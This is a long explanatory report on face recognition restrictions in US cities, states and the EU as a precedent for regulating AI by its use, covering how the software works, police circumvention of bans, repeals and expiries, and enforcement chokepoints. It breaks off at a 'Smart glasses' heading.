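# Face recognition restrictions as a precedent for regulating AI by its use

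## What has been restricted, and what does regulating AI by its use mean?

Face recognition software compares a face in an image with stored faces to verify or find out who a person is. People unlock phones with it, border agencies check travelers with it, and some supermarkets use it to spot known shoplifters at the door. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to forbid its own departments to use it. Other cities, several states and the European Union have since banned, paused or set conditions on particular uses, while mostly leaving the underlying models legal.

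People treat face recognition as a precedent mainly because it was among the first AI capabilities that legislatures restricted by name. Most other AI legislation is much newer. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the number in 2024. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. San Francisco restricted face recognition in 2019, so face recognition offers a longer record than almost any other area of how rules about the use of AI fare over time.

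### How the software works

*Facial Recognition Technology* (National Academies, 2024) does not count software that guesses a person's age, sex or mood as face recognition. Such software analyzes one image, while face recognition compares two.

The comparison takes four steps. A detector finds the face in the picture, then usually straightens, crops and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on labeled photos of many people, so that photos of the same person produce similar templates despite changes in lighting, pose and age. A short piece of code then compares two templates and produces a similarity score. Finally, the software reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the system's owner chooses, often on the advice of the company that makes or sells the system.

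Each vendor picks its own scale for similarity scores. The National Academies mention one that runs from 0 to 1 and another that runs from 0 to 19,000. A score is therefore not a probability, and 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that two photos show the same person. There is also no correct threshold for declaring a match. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software matches photos of two different people, but more misses, in which it fails to match two photos of the same person. Somebody has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer depends on what the system is for.

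Engineers distinguish verification from identification. In verification, or one-to-one matching, a person claims an identity and the software compares their face with the single record for that identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, or one-to-many matching, the software searches for a face in a gallery, a stored set of faces, usually with names attached. A shop's watchlist, a gallery of people it is looking for, may hold a few hundred images, while Clearview AI, a company that collects photos from social media and other websites, claims to hold 30 billion.

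An identification search has two settings: the number of candidates to return, and the threshold for how similar a face must be to count as a candidate (NPL, Britain's national measurement laboratory, 2025). Police investigators commonly set no threshold and ask for a ranked list of the most similar faces. The search then returns a full list even if the person is not in the gallery, and a human reviewer has to pick one of the candidates or reject them all.

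Face recognition software is now extremely accurate with good photos. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a gallery of 12 million police mugshots. Those were standardized photos of cooperative people, and accuracy drops sharply without such conditions. Algorithms of the same generation all failed when testers gave them an image of a Boston Marathon bomber that was blurred, shadowed and taken from above.

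### Why the risk depends on the use

The expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the error rate, so you can learn little from the error rate alone. Suppose, for example, that the software makes one false match in every million comparisons of two different people. That rate is realistic enough, since Biometric Update, a trade publication, gives it as the default at which the US standards agency NIST reports results in its one-to-one test. The other figures below are illustrative.

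| Setting | Comparisons | Expected false matches | What a false match leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger tries once to unlock a phone | 1 | 0.000001 | The stranger gets into the phone |
| An investigator searches a gallery of 10 million faces once | 10,000,000 | 10 | Ten wrong faces on a screen, for someone to review |
| A shop compares 20,000 visitors a day with a watchlist of 500 | 20,000 × 500 = 10,000,000 | 10 a day | Up to ten innocent customers whom a guard may confront |

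The same software gives the investigator and the shop ten errors each. The investigator sees all ten wrong faces together, at a desk, and has time to discard them, though a careless reviewer may pick one and the police may then arrest the wrong person. The shop's errors fall on ten separate shoppers. Each visitor has only a 1 in 2,000 risk of being wrongly matched, but the shop could still have up to ten confrontations that day.

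Real systems confuse some pairs of people more easily than others, which this arithmetic ignores. Current algorithms almost always fail to tell identical twins apart. The National Academies report that most algorithms produce more false matches among women, the very young and the very old, and that many also do so among people of African, East Asian or South Asian descent. The ten customers would therefore not be a random sample of the shop's visitors. Bigger galleries also contain closer lookalikes. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews one experiment, with galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of gallery size, so each tenfold increase in size reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

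In 2024 a New Zealand grocery company, Foodstuffs North Island, tested face recognition in 25 supermarkets for seven months, while the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, ran an inquiry alongside. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, many of them of the same people. The system raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches and 534, about three in ten, were unconfirmed. If all 25 stores ran the system throughout, each averaged one unconfirmed alert roughly every ten days, a hundredth of the rate for the imaginary shop in the table. A stricter threshold, a shorter watchlist or fewer visitors could each explain part of the gap.

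The regulator concluded that the trial complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act, largely because of safeguards such as deleting nearly all scans within a minute. Sagen disputes that conclusion in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. Two people were supposed to check each alert before staff approached a customer. Sagen reports that this check failed in up to 13 cases, and that in another 104 the stores' notes were too poor to show what had happened. Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures, but it seems fairer to say that nobody knows how many customers staff wrongly approached, which is a problem for a system whose safety depends on the human check.

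Face recognition can do harm even when it identifies people correctly. Madison Square Garden, the New York arena company, has used it to keep out lawyers whose firms are suing the company. *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) describes how staff at Radio City Music Hall turned away a mother chaperoning a Girl Scout troop because of where she worked, after the software correctly identified her. More accurate algorithms weaken the case for restrictions justified by the software's errors, but they don't prevent this kind of harm.

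The National Academies' *Use Cases* chapter lists dozens of applications, including phone unlocking, a watchlist that competing grocery stores compile together, and the tracking of individuals across a city. The National Academies consider blanket rules hard to write because the consequences of a mistake differ so much among these applications.

### What forms the restrictions take

A ban prohibits a use outright, usually with some exceptions. Portland, Oregon, adopted one in September 2020 that covers private businesses as well as city agencies. A company may have to pay $1,000 for each day it violates the ban, according to Akin Gump's *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US*. People can still unlock their own phones with their faces.

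A moratorium is a ban meant to end on a set date or when stated conditions are met. The best-known American example, which has not become law, is a bill Senator Edward Markey proposed in 2021 to bar federal agencies from using face recognition until Congress specifically approved it. The bill failed and its supporters tried again in 2023, according to Fidler and Hurwitz in *An Overview of Facial Recognition Technology Regulation in the United States*. Kimery (2026), in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*, reports that they revived the proposal in broader form in September 2026.

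Under a use-case license, the deployer (the shop, agency or person that uses a system) needs official permission for one specified purpose and setting. The regulator licenses an intended use, which is a written statement of who may use the system, on whom, where and for which decisions. A grocery chain might get permission to compare people who enter three named stores with a watchlist of convicted shoplifters. It would need another license before its marketing staff could use the same cameras to identify big spenders. Such licenses exist mostly as proposals. Virginia has adopted part of the idea, since its police may use only software that performs well in NIST's tests, but other rules govern what they may use it for.

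The mildest restrictions allow a use as long as people know about it or agree to it. In September 2026 the legislature of Monroe County, New York, unanimously adopted a law requiring stores to tell customers if they collect biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as face templates or fingerprints (Fanelli, 2026, *New law will require Monroe County stores to declare use*). Syracuse, also in New York, has a stricter rule that prohibits businesses that serve the public from using biometric surveillance without explicit written consent in advance (ID Tech Wire, 2026, *Syracuse passes biometric surveillance ban for public-facing businesses*). The headline calls this a ban, and it nearly is one for a camera at the door, because no shop can collect a signature from everybody who walks in, though a customer who wants to pay by face could still sign up.

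### From San Francisco to late 2026

Illinois had regulated the collection and use of biometric data as early as 2008. The restrictions that single out face recognition or its close relatives came later:

- **May 2019.** San Francisco bans use by city departments, as Fortune (2019) reported at the time. Private companies remain free to use it, MIT Technology Review notes in *Why San Francisco's ban on face recognition is only the start*.
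- **September 2020.** Portland extends its ban to private businesses, which, according to Biometric Update's *Portland, Oregon bans face biometrics for businesses and local police*, no earlier ban had done.
- **2021.** Minneapolis and King County, Washington, ban government use, and Baltimore restricts businesses and individuals too. Maine prohibits the technology in most areas of government, the ACLU of Maine reports. Virginia limits local and campus police.
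- **2023.** Anchorage, Alaska, adopts a near-total ban on government use. In December the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, bars one company, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, from using face recognition.
- **2024.** The European Union adopts its AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of face recognition.
- **May 2026.** Syracuse passes its consent rule. Erie County, New York, forbids businesses to collect, store or sell customers' biometric data.
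- **September 2026.** Monroe County adopts its notice rule, and the federal moratorium bill returns to Congress.

New York City may be next. Lane reports that by August 2026 a bill to stop businesses from scanning customers' faces had 28 sponsors on the 51-member council and the support of the mayor's administration, but lacked the support of the council's speaker. In mid-November S.T.O.P., a local privacy group, was still calling on the council to act.

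American lawmakers restricted government use of face recognition before they turned to its use by businesses. Of 18 localities counted by the security trade magazine SDM in 2021, only Portland and Baltimore had restricted private use. Constitutional law partly explains this. Fidler and Hurwitz point out that the privacy protections Americans draw from the First and Fourth Amendments bind only the government, so a business may generally record and track people in public unless a statute forbids it. No federal statute contained a general prohibition when the National Academies surveyed the field in 2024.

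New York City's notice rule, the mildest form of restriction, helped prompt the local laws of 2026. The city already required businesses to disclose biometric collection, and Central Current, a Syracuse news outlet, traces the "statewide scramble" to regulate back to the signs that the supermarket chain Wegmans had to post there. Erie County adopted a ban, the strictest form of restriction, after Wegmans confirmed that it used face recognition at some stores, as WKBW reports in *Erie County bans businesses from collecting, storing or selling customers' biometric data*.

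### Use, model or developer

Nearly all these laws are use-based regulation, meaning rules that apply to what someone does with an AI system, whatever model it runs on. A shop in Portland that scans its customers' faces breaks the law regardless of how well the software works or where it came from.

Model-based regulation applies to models based on their properties, such as the amount of computing power used to train them. It might require safety tests before release for every model above some computing threshold, regardless of what customers later do with it. Entity-based regulation applies to the companies that develop models, based for example on how much they spend on research each year. A company above the spending threshold would have certain duties across all its work, perhaps publishing a safety plan or undergoing outside audits. Proposals of these two types mostly concern frontier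 AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the field more finely, into seven stages from chip makers through model developers and application deployers to end users. They argue that rules work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the actor best placed to prevent a given harm.

Laws do not always fit one type. Virginia regulates a use, policing, but whether it permits that use depends on a property of the model, its test results. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Baltimore's ordinance did not allow anyone in the city to "obtain, retain, access, or use" a face surveillance system, which made possession an offense as well as use.

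Erie County's law restricts a particular step in face recognition. When Mark Poloncarz, the county executive, signed it, he assured businesses that they could keep their security cameras and use them against theft. But he told WSHU (2026) that they may not convert the footage into stored biometric information. A shop may therefore film everyone who enters, but it breaks the law if its software turns a face into a template and keeps it.

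## Have American bans on face recognition been obeyed, and have they lasted?

Erie County's law is too new to have a compliance record, but American bans on police use go back to 2019. By 2024, the state of Vermont and 21 cities or counties across 11 states had adopted one, according to a trade association's count in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. No agency inspects all these places, so the evidence on compliance comes from officials' answers to reporters, police emails that reporters obtained, and the reports that San Francisco's law requires its police to file.

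### Getting a name without running the software

The Markup's 2021 article *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans using official documents and interviews with local officials. In six of the cities, officials told the reporters, or had already said in public, that police could still get face recognition results from other agencies or from businesses. The six were Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison in Wisconsin, Alameda in California, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts.

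A ban in its plainest form forbids a city's employees to buy or operate face recognition software, but a detective can easily get around it by having someone else run the search. The detective emails a suspect's photo to a police force in the next town, or to a fusion center, an office where federal, state and local agencies pool information. Someone there runs the search, which their own rules allow, and sends back a likely match. The detective then looks for ordinary evidence against that person, and the case file may never mention the search. A shop can also supply a name if its own face recognition system identifies a shoplifter and the staff call the police.

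Pittsburgh's ordinance explicitly exempts "databases, programs, and technology regulated, operated, maintained, and published by another government entity." Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ordinance under protest, told colleagues that it "does not stop facial recognition," since the city was already using the technology through the state of Pennsylvania. Boston, Madison and Alameda have similar language. In Alameda, an assistant city manager testified that police might benefit from the FBI's software during a crime spree, but that the city would not pay for it or seek it directly.

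Police elsewhere differed on whose face recognition results they could accept. Easthampton's police would accept results from another police agency but not from a business. Northampton's police chief thought both were acceptable. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) concluded that Northampton's law allows neither, because it forbids the police to spend any resources on face recognition, including staff time.

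Officials in these six cities were mostly describing what they believed the law allowed, so the cities should not be counted as six cases of disobedience. The review is better evidence of how much the bans cover than of whether police obey them. It also relies on what officials chose to admit. The six do not include San Francisco or Austin, the two cities where reporters later found officers breaking the rules.

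Both cities had tried to close the gap when they drafted their bans. San Francisco's ordinance made it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology or "any information obtained from" it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019). The San Francisco Board of Supervisors later narrowed the ban on the technology itself to city-issued software and devices, but kept the clause about information. Austin's resolution also covers "information obtained" from face recognition, though the city manager can approve exceptions for imminent danger. Under wording like this, a detective who asks a neighboring agency for a match breaks the rules by using the result.

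The clause was tested within about a year. San Francisco police circulated a bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center, ran the photo through its own software and sent back a name. The police said that they had not asked for a search and that several officers had already recognized the suspect. City officials insisted that the ban prevented the department from using the match. Mike Sena, the center's director, told The Markup that the center was not subject to San Francisco's ban and ran a search whenever it received an identification request. Even if a city forbids its officers to request a match, it can't easily make them disregard one that another agency sends.

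### The searches in San Francisco and Austin

MacMillan (2024) reviewed police documents from both cities for the Washington Post and found that San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since the ban took effect. Two officers asked a fusion center for help with robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police of neighboring Daly City about a stabbing. None of the five searches produced a match. A department spokesman acknowledged that the requests violated the ordinance but would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The department faced no consequences from the city.

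Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that subscribed to Clearview AI. In at least six cases, they had explicitly asked for a search. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and an Austin detective wrote that the robbery unit had passed on that officer's name. Some of the searches appear to have led to the right suspect, or at least to someone prosecutors then charged. In one robbery case, the court documents cited a hand tattoo and clothing that appeared in a social media video. The accused man says he is innocent. Austin's police department said that nobody had authorized the searches and that it would review them.

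Clearview's own rules did not prevent this either. The company forbids police customers to share their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it told them it would restrict the export of search results, but the Leander officer pasted pictures into emails instead.

The stricter wording therefore did not stop officers from asking, but it made their requests violations, and San Francisco's police had to account for them. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told the Post he was wary of prosecuting cases that might rest on such information. In Pittsburgh the same emails would probably have been lawful, and nobody would have had much reason to count them.

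### How much the known cases reveal

The true number of violations may be higher than the known number. Investigators rarely mention face recognition in their reports, even where it is legal. They treat a match as a lead, not as evidence, so prosecutors in most places don't have to tell the defendant about it. The Markup describes Miami arrest reports in which police wrote only that they had identified protesters by "investigative means." Boudin also suspects San Francisco's police of sending out fliers of suspects in the expectation that another agency will run the photos through face recognition without being asked. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory." The official count is also slightly uncertain, since Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports that the police admitted to six circumventions, not five.

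Even so, the known searches are far fewer than in a city without a ban. Tracol (2025), in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities*, cites a figure of 22,000 uses by New York's police between 2017 and 2021. But police in New Orleans, which allows searches under restrictions, told Governing in 2023 that they had received approval for ten searches since the previous year (*How Should Government Regulate Emerging Technology?*).

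| City | Rule for police | Period | Known searches | Per year, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No ban | 2017–2021 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| New Orleans | Approval needed, listed crimes only | 2022–2023 | 10 | 10 |
| Austin | Ban, including on results | May 2022–January 2024 | At least 13 | 8 |
| San Francisco | Ban, including on results | 2019–2023 | At least 5 | 1 |

New York has about nine times Austin's population. At New York's rate, Austin's police would have run about 600 searches a year, so the known cases are a little over 1% of the number we might expect without a ban. The Post's documents concern only one neighboring force, and Austin's police may well have asked others. But if the ban had made no difference, the reporters would have missed nearly 99% of the searches, which is hard to believe when each one meant asking a favor of an officer in another town. The bans probably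 cut the number of searches a great deal, mostly by making them inconvenient.

The row for New Orleans complicates this, because a city that permits searches but requires approval for each one has about as few in these figures as a city that bans them. Police departments also differ in size, habits and record-keeping, and New York's may be an unusually heavy user. More seriously, the New Orleans figure left out a great deal. While the department was reporting ten approved searches, a private camera network was sending its officers live face recognition alerts that appeared in none of the city's official reports.

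The bans' effect on crime is much less clear. Tracol, drawing on the US Commission on Civil Rights, writes that the benefits of police face recognition "lack clear quantifiable evidence." Some forces publish success rates. Austrian police identified 83 suspects in 581 uses, about one in seven. In New Orleans, four of the ten searches returned possible matches, and police identified the person in two of those cases, though they credited the identifications to further investigation or a separate case. These figures don't show how many of these people the police would have found without face recognition, so they can't show whether a city with a ban solves fewer crimes.

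### San Francisco's ban since 2024

In July 2024 the nonprofit Secure Justice sued San Francisco over the ordinance, which its director, Brian Hofer, had helped to draft. Much of the complaint concerns paperwork, alleging that the police failed to submit policies for 42 surveillance technologies. It also alleges that they broke the face recognition ban by outsourcing searches to Daly City and the fusion center, and, according to KALW (2024), that their annual reports omitted multiple instances. Hofer told 48 Hills in the summer of 2026 that the case was still in litigation (*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*).

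The lawsuit matters partly because the ordinance depends on private parties to enforce it. Someone who discovers a violation must first notify the city, which then has 30 days to fix the problem. If it doesn't, they can sue and recover their legal fees if they win, as 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) explains. In September 2025 three supervisors, members of the city's legislature, proposed to end the right to recover fees. One of them, Matt Dorsey, said that the provision encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits" and that the advocates who wrote it stood to profit from it. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that without the provision police would face no financial consequences for breaking the law.

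Dorsey has a point that suing is an expensive way to learn whether a department follows the rules. But the city has not set up a cheaper one. San Francisco Controller's Office's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) is an official audit of the ordinance, and it found that no city body was responsible for monitoring compliance. The auditors also list several ways in which the law covers less than it seems to:

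- The District Attorney and the Sheriff are county officers under California law, and both have exempted themselves by letter. Face recognition software is among the technologies that their exemptions cover.
- Departments may buy products that can recognize faces, provided they leave that function off.
- Since March 2024, when voters passed a measure called Proposition E, police no longer need an approved policy to use drones in vehicle pursuits, including drones with face recognition.

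San Francisco still has its ban, but the city has made violations harder to discover. The five known searches appeared in an annual report that the ordinance required. In December 2024 the supervisors changed the requirement to one report every two years. In July 2026 they voted 7–4 for a 362-page bill to simplify the city's laws, which also cut audits of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years, according to Mission Local (2026). Supervisor Jackie Fielder specifically objected to the audit change, but it passed with the rest of the bill.

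### The restrictions that ended

Virginia's restriction lasted about a year. In 2021 the state stopped local and campus police from using face recognition directly, after news broke that police in Norfolk had used it without the knowledge of the mayor or most of the city council. Late amendments made the bill stricter and surprised some police forces already accustomed to the software. The law had the usual gap, since the state police could still run searches for local departments. In 2022 the legislature replaced it with a law that permits listed uses, including identifying victims, missing persons and people whom police reasonably suspect of a crime. The software must score at least 98% in NIST's tests across races and genders.

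Scott Surovell, who sponsored the 2022 law, told Governing that legislators had not properly discussed the stricter amendments. Another legislator called the 2021 restriction a "timeout." On that view, it worked as intended, because the state used the time to write more detailed rules. Those rules have been more stable than the ban. Virginia planned to re-examine them in 2025, and that year Tracol still described local police as free to run face recognition searches without a warrant on reasonable suspicion, citing a version of the statute that takes effect on July 1, 2026.

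California got no such rules. In 2019 it barred police from using face recognition with body cameras, but only for three years. Phil Ting, one of the bill's sponsors, told Governing that the legislature would not have accepted anything longer. An attempt to renew the ban failed by two votes. In March 2023, after the ban had expired, Ting said, "We actually have no safeguards." Baltimore's 2021 ordinance, which restricted businesses and individuals, was also set to expire, at the end of 2022, and the city council let it lapse.

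The New Orleans city council banned face recognition in 2020, a month after The Lens, a local news outlet, reported that police had been using it despite years of denials. Violent crime then rose. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police leadership argued that the software would help, and in July 2022 the council replaced the ban with restrictions. This looks more like a repeal, since the mayor asked for the reversal and the council passed a new ordinance, though the magazine Governing describes it as a two-year ban that the city allowed to expire.

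The 2022 rules let police use face recognition to investigate 47 kinds of crime, from murder to purse snatching. A state fusion center ran the searches, and officers could not make an arrest based on a match alone. The council had considered requiring a judge's approval for each search, but the judges declined, saying they didn't understand the technology well enough.

From early 2023 police also received matches from Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by a former police officer. It had more than 200 cameras capable of recognizing faces, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025). Bolts reports that the nonprofit bought and placed the cameras, kept the database of suspects and monitored the footage. Its system compared everyone who passed with a watchlist and alerted officers on their phones when it found a match. At least 34 arrests followed, according to Biometric Update, and the police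 reported none of them to the council, although the ordinance required quarterly reports.

The Markup had found the same gap in 2021, but on a smaller scale. An Austin detective had to email a colleague about one suspect at a time, whereas New Orleans officers received matches automatically. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the alerts broke the ordinance, which permitted some face recognition but not live matching by an outside organization.

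Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, suspended the alerts in April 2025 after concluding that they probably violated the ordinance. Biometric Update reports that she then asked the council to legalize them, citing the search for ten escaped prisoners, one of whom Project NOLA had tracked by face. A council member introduced an ordinance to authorize the system but withdrew it in August 2025, saying through a spokesperson that it needed further study (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). The pause on the alerts may not have held. In April 2026, Stanley (2026) reported in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* that the program was still running, and in more troubling ways than the first reports had described. Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the program, but Kirkpatrick had also thought the alerts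 were probably illegal.

### Why some bans lasted longer

Most of the local police bans seem to have survived, at least on paper. By March 2023 the advocacy group Fight for the Future had counted 22 places that had passed one, including Vermont, and Governing noted only that at least one had since eased its ban. Because the group counted bans passed, its total could include some that were later repealed.

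Expiry dates best explain the failures. A ban with an expiry date ends unless its supporters win a majority to renew it, so it can lapse because the legislature is divided or busy, whereas a permanent ban stays until its opponents win a majority to repeal it. California's renewal failed by only two votes, and opponents might never have won a majority to repeal a permanent ban. Lawmakers don't need an expiry date to reverse a ban, however, and Virginia and New Orleans both passed new laws to replace theirs.

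In those two places, police had already used the software before the ban. Officers who have used a tool can describe cases in which it helped, and they have a reason to ask for it back. Somerville, Massachusetts, acted earlier, banning face recognition as a precaution because the software was spreading among other municipalities with little public process. Its council later created a procedure for approving surveillance technology in general. Ben Ewen-Campen, who sponsored the ban, thought blocking the use quickly was more important than waiting for nuanced rules.

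Crime had a less consistent effect. Concern about it helped end the ban in New Orleans, but San Francisco's voters, who also wanted to give the police more freedom, created exemptions and left the ban in place. There are too few cases to separate these causes properly. New Orleans, for example, had rising crime, a police force that already used the software and, if Governing is right, a ban with an expiry date.

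### Pausing other uses of AI

Legislatures that pause other uses of AI will usually do so to gain time to write rules, as Virginia's legislators said they did. California's experience suggests that a fixed end date is a poor way to get those rules, since the pause can expire with nothing to replace it. It is safer to keep the ban until replacement rules take effect, or to write fallback rules that apply automatically when it ends. The federal moratorium bill takes roughly the first approach, as the moratorium would last until Congress specifically approved a use. But that bill has failed repeatedly, and Ting could not persuade California's legislature to extend its ban for even a fourth year. Lawmakers who distrust open-ended bans may accept only a temporary one. If so, its supporters should start work on the permanent rules immediately.

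There is also a decent argument for letting bans expire. Software improves, and a ban that made sense for an inaccurate system may make less sense for an accurate one. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that prefers safeguards to bans, told Governing that a tool unfit for one police department at one time might suit another department later. But a required review would address this concern just as well, without lifting the ban when legislators fail to agree.

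The timing of a restriction matters more for AI than it did for face recognition, because office workers can start using a general-purpose chatbot for a new task without buying anything. By the time a city council debates a pause on using AI to assess welfare claims, its staff may have relied on such tools for months, as the police in New Orleans had relied on face recognition for years. The pause would also have to cover the software's results, because otherwise a contractor could run the model and email the city its recommendations.

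## Can a use be prohibited when anyone can download the model?

Detectives in Austin asked police in Leander to run face recognition searches for them because Leander subscribed to Clearview AI. The detectives could have downloaded face recognition software for free in a few minutes, but they could not have identified their suspects with it alone, because a free model doesn't come with a database of photos labeled with names.

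A ban on a use can therefore still be enforced after models become widely available, if the use also depends on something that remains scarce. The scarce thing is a chokepoint, because few parties control it and an authority can enforce a rule on them. Whether face recognition has such a chokepoint depends largely on who is using it and for what.

### How the models became free

In 2015 Florian Schroff, Dmitry Kalenichenko and James Philbin of Google published FaceNet, a method for training a neural network to turn faces into templates. The training software takes three photos at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and measures how far apart their templates are. It then adjusts the network until, for as many trios as possible,

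distance between the same person's photos + margin < distance between different people's photos

where the margin is a fixed safety gap. A network that has learned this from millions of photos can also separate people who weren't in the training set, which is what makes it useful. Google kept its network and its photos, but the paper explained the method well enough for others to copy it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University soon released a free version, OpenFace, complete with trained models.

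ArcFace, which Jiankang Deng, Jia Guo and colleagues published in 2018, improved on this with public data. During training, each person has a direction, and the network has to place each photo of them at a small angle θ from that direction. Earlier methods of this type scored a photo by cos θ, which is highest when the angle is zero. ArcFace uses cos(θ + m), where m is usually 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Every photo then scores as if it were 29 degrees further from its person's direction, so the network has to bunch each person's photos much more tightly.

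The developers put their code and trained models online in a library called InsightFace. Anyone may use the code, but the trained models are licensed only for non-commercial research. A shop that uses the models commercially breaches the license, but the files run just as well.

Training photos have proved equally hard to take back. In 2016 Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photos of some 100,000 people, gathered from the web without their consent. It withdrew the set in 2019 after critics pointed out that many of the "celebrities" were private individuals or journalists. By then other researchers had made copies and cleaned-up versions, one of which ArcFace's developers had used. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan found in 2021 that papers based on such copies kept appearing after the withdrawal. Deleting every copy would still have left the trained models in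 use, since a trained network can run without its training photos.

### Free models and the NIST tests

The whole industry improved while these methods spread. In 2018, NIST found that at least 28 developers had overtaken the best algorithm of late 2013. By 2019, it put the best algorithms' miss rate with good portraits close to 0.1%.

The best commercial software is still improving. The French company IDEMIA reported first place in every mugshot search that NIST tested in its latest round, and over 40% fewer errors on visa photos than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). But a customer who can't get the best software has many alternatives. In March 2026 Biometric Update counted more than 350 algorithms in NIST's one-to-one test. An Iris ID algorithm that placed just ahead of the middle failed to match 1.08%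 of true pairs of border photos at NIST's default setting. The developers near the top include QazSmartVision of Kazakhstan, CloudWalk of China and Innovatrics of Slovakia, so no single government could cut off the supply.

NIST tests the software that developers send in, so its rankings are of little direct help in judging what a hobbyist can download. But in 2021 InsightFace's developers reported first place in the visa photo category of the one-to-one test, using a training method whose code they had published, so the knowledge needed to reach the top was public. The model they submitted may not be one they give away, and the free models are probably some way behind the best products.

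The accuracy gap between a free model and the best product matters more when the gallery of photos being searched is larger. Suppose the free model misses 1% of the people it should recognize and the best product misses 0.1%. A shop checking faces against a watchlist would hardly notice the difference, since the free model would still catch 99 of every 100 returning shoplifters whom the cameras saw clearly. The difference would be obvious to someone searching the 30 billion photos Clearview claims to have. At one false match per million comparisons, a single search would return about 30,000 wrong faces, and a weaker model would rank the right face lower among them.

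### Looking for a chokepoint

A working system needs more than a model. The table compares a shop that runs a watchlist with a private person who wants to identify strangers in the street.

| Part of the system | Chokepoint for the shop? | Chokepoint for the private person? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | No | No |
| Gallery linked to names | No, the shop makes its own | Yes, few companies hold one large enough |
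| Cameras | No | No, a phone is enough |
| Premises | Yes | No |
| Vendor contract | Usually | No |
| App store | No | Partly, for ready-made apps |
| Payment processor | Hardly | Partly, for paid search services |

Storage does not explain why large galleries are scarce. A template from a model like ArcFace is usually 512 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes. A watchlist of 500 people therefore needs about 1 megabyte, less than many single photos. Templates for 30 billion photos would need about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

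The hard part of identifying strangers is collecting faces to compare them with. Someone has to copy billions of web pages, record where each face came from, and keep going while websites try to block the copying. Few companies have done this, and the best known are Clearview AI and the face search site PimEyes. A rule against building these collections, like the EU's ban on scraping faces, can therefore make strangers harder to identify even though the models are free to download.

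It does nothing about small galleries. No component in the table is scarce for someone who wants to know whenever a former partner walks past a window. That person needs a cheap camera and one photo, and the face recognition is easy.

Controlling cameras can limit face recognition only when someone needs many of them in good positions. Anyone who wants to spot people all over a city, as Project NOLA did in New Orleans, needs walls and lampposts for the cameras, and property owners and the city can refuse permission.

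Vendor contracts make a prohibition easier to enforce. A shop could run a free face recognition model on its own computer, but it would have to connect the cameras, write the alert software and fix everything when it broke. Most shops would rather pay a company to do this. An investigator can then ask for the contract and invoices, and a regulator can deal with one vendor instead of each shop it supplies. A supermarket chain with its own engineers could do without a vendor, but it would have to trust every engineer involved to keep quiet.

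### Why a shop is easier to police than a person

A shop that runs a banned face recognition system has an address, money to pay a fine and employees who may talk. It also breaks the law every day the system runs. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee, a customer or an inspector has a combined 1% chance of exposing it each day. After a year, the chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. At the same daily risk, a private person who identifies strangers on a single afternoon has a 1% chance of being exposed. The shop could also owe $365,000 after a year at Portland's rate of up to $1,000 a day.

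A stadium would also have difficulty hiding its use of face recognition, because it gains nothing from recognizing people unless it treats them differently, which can reveal the system. The mother whom Radio City Music Hall turned away learned about the face recognition because staff stopped her at the door.

A business can easily hide its use of face recognition. Guards could follow a shopper whom the software had flagged, and the shopper would never know why. A camera that feeds face recognition software looks just like one that doesn't. San Francisco's police were at least as easy to identify as any shop, yet reporters still had to go through documents to find five face recognition searches. Laws on private use therefore need some way to reveal violations, such as a power to inspect the software or a duty to post signs like those at Wegmans in New York City.

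When a private person uses face recognition, there is usually nothing to inspect. Bystanders can't tell whether somebody with a phone is filming them, identifying them or reading a message. Only the user sees the result, and they may not act on it for weeks. A police officer who suspected a violation would normally need legal grounds to search the phone, and seeing someone point it at a stranger is unlikely to be enough.

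### Smart glasses

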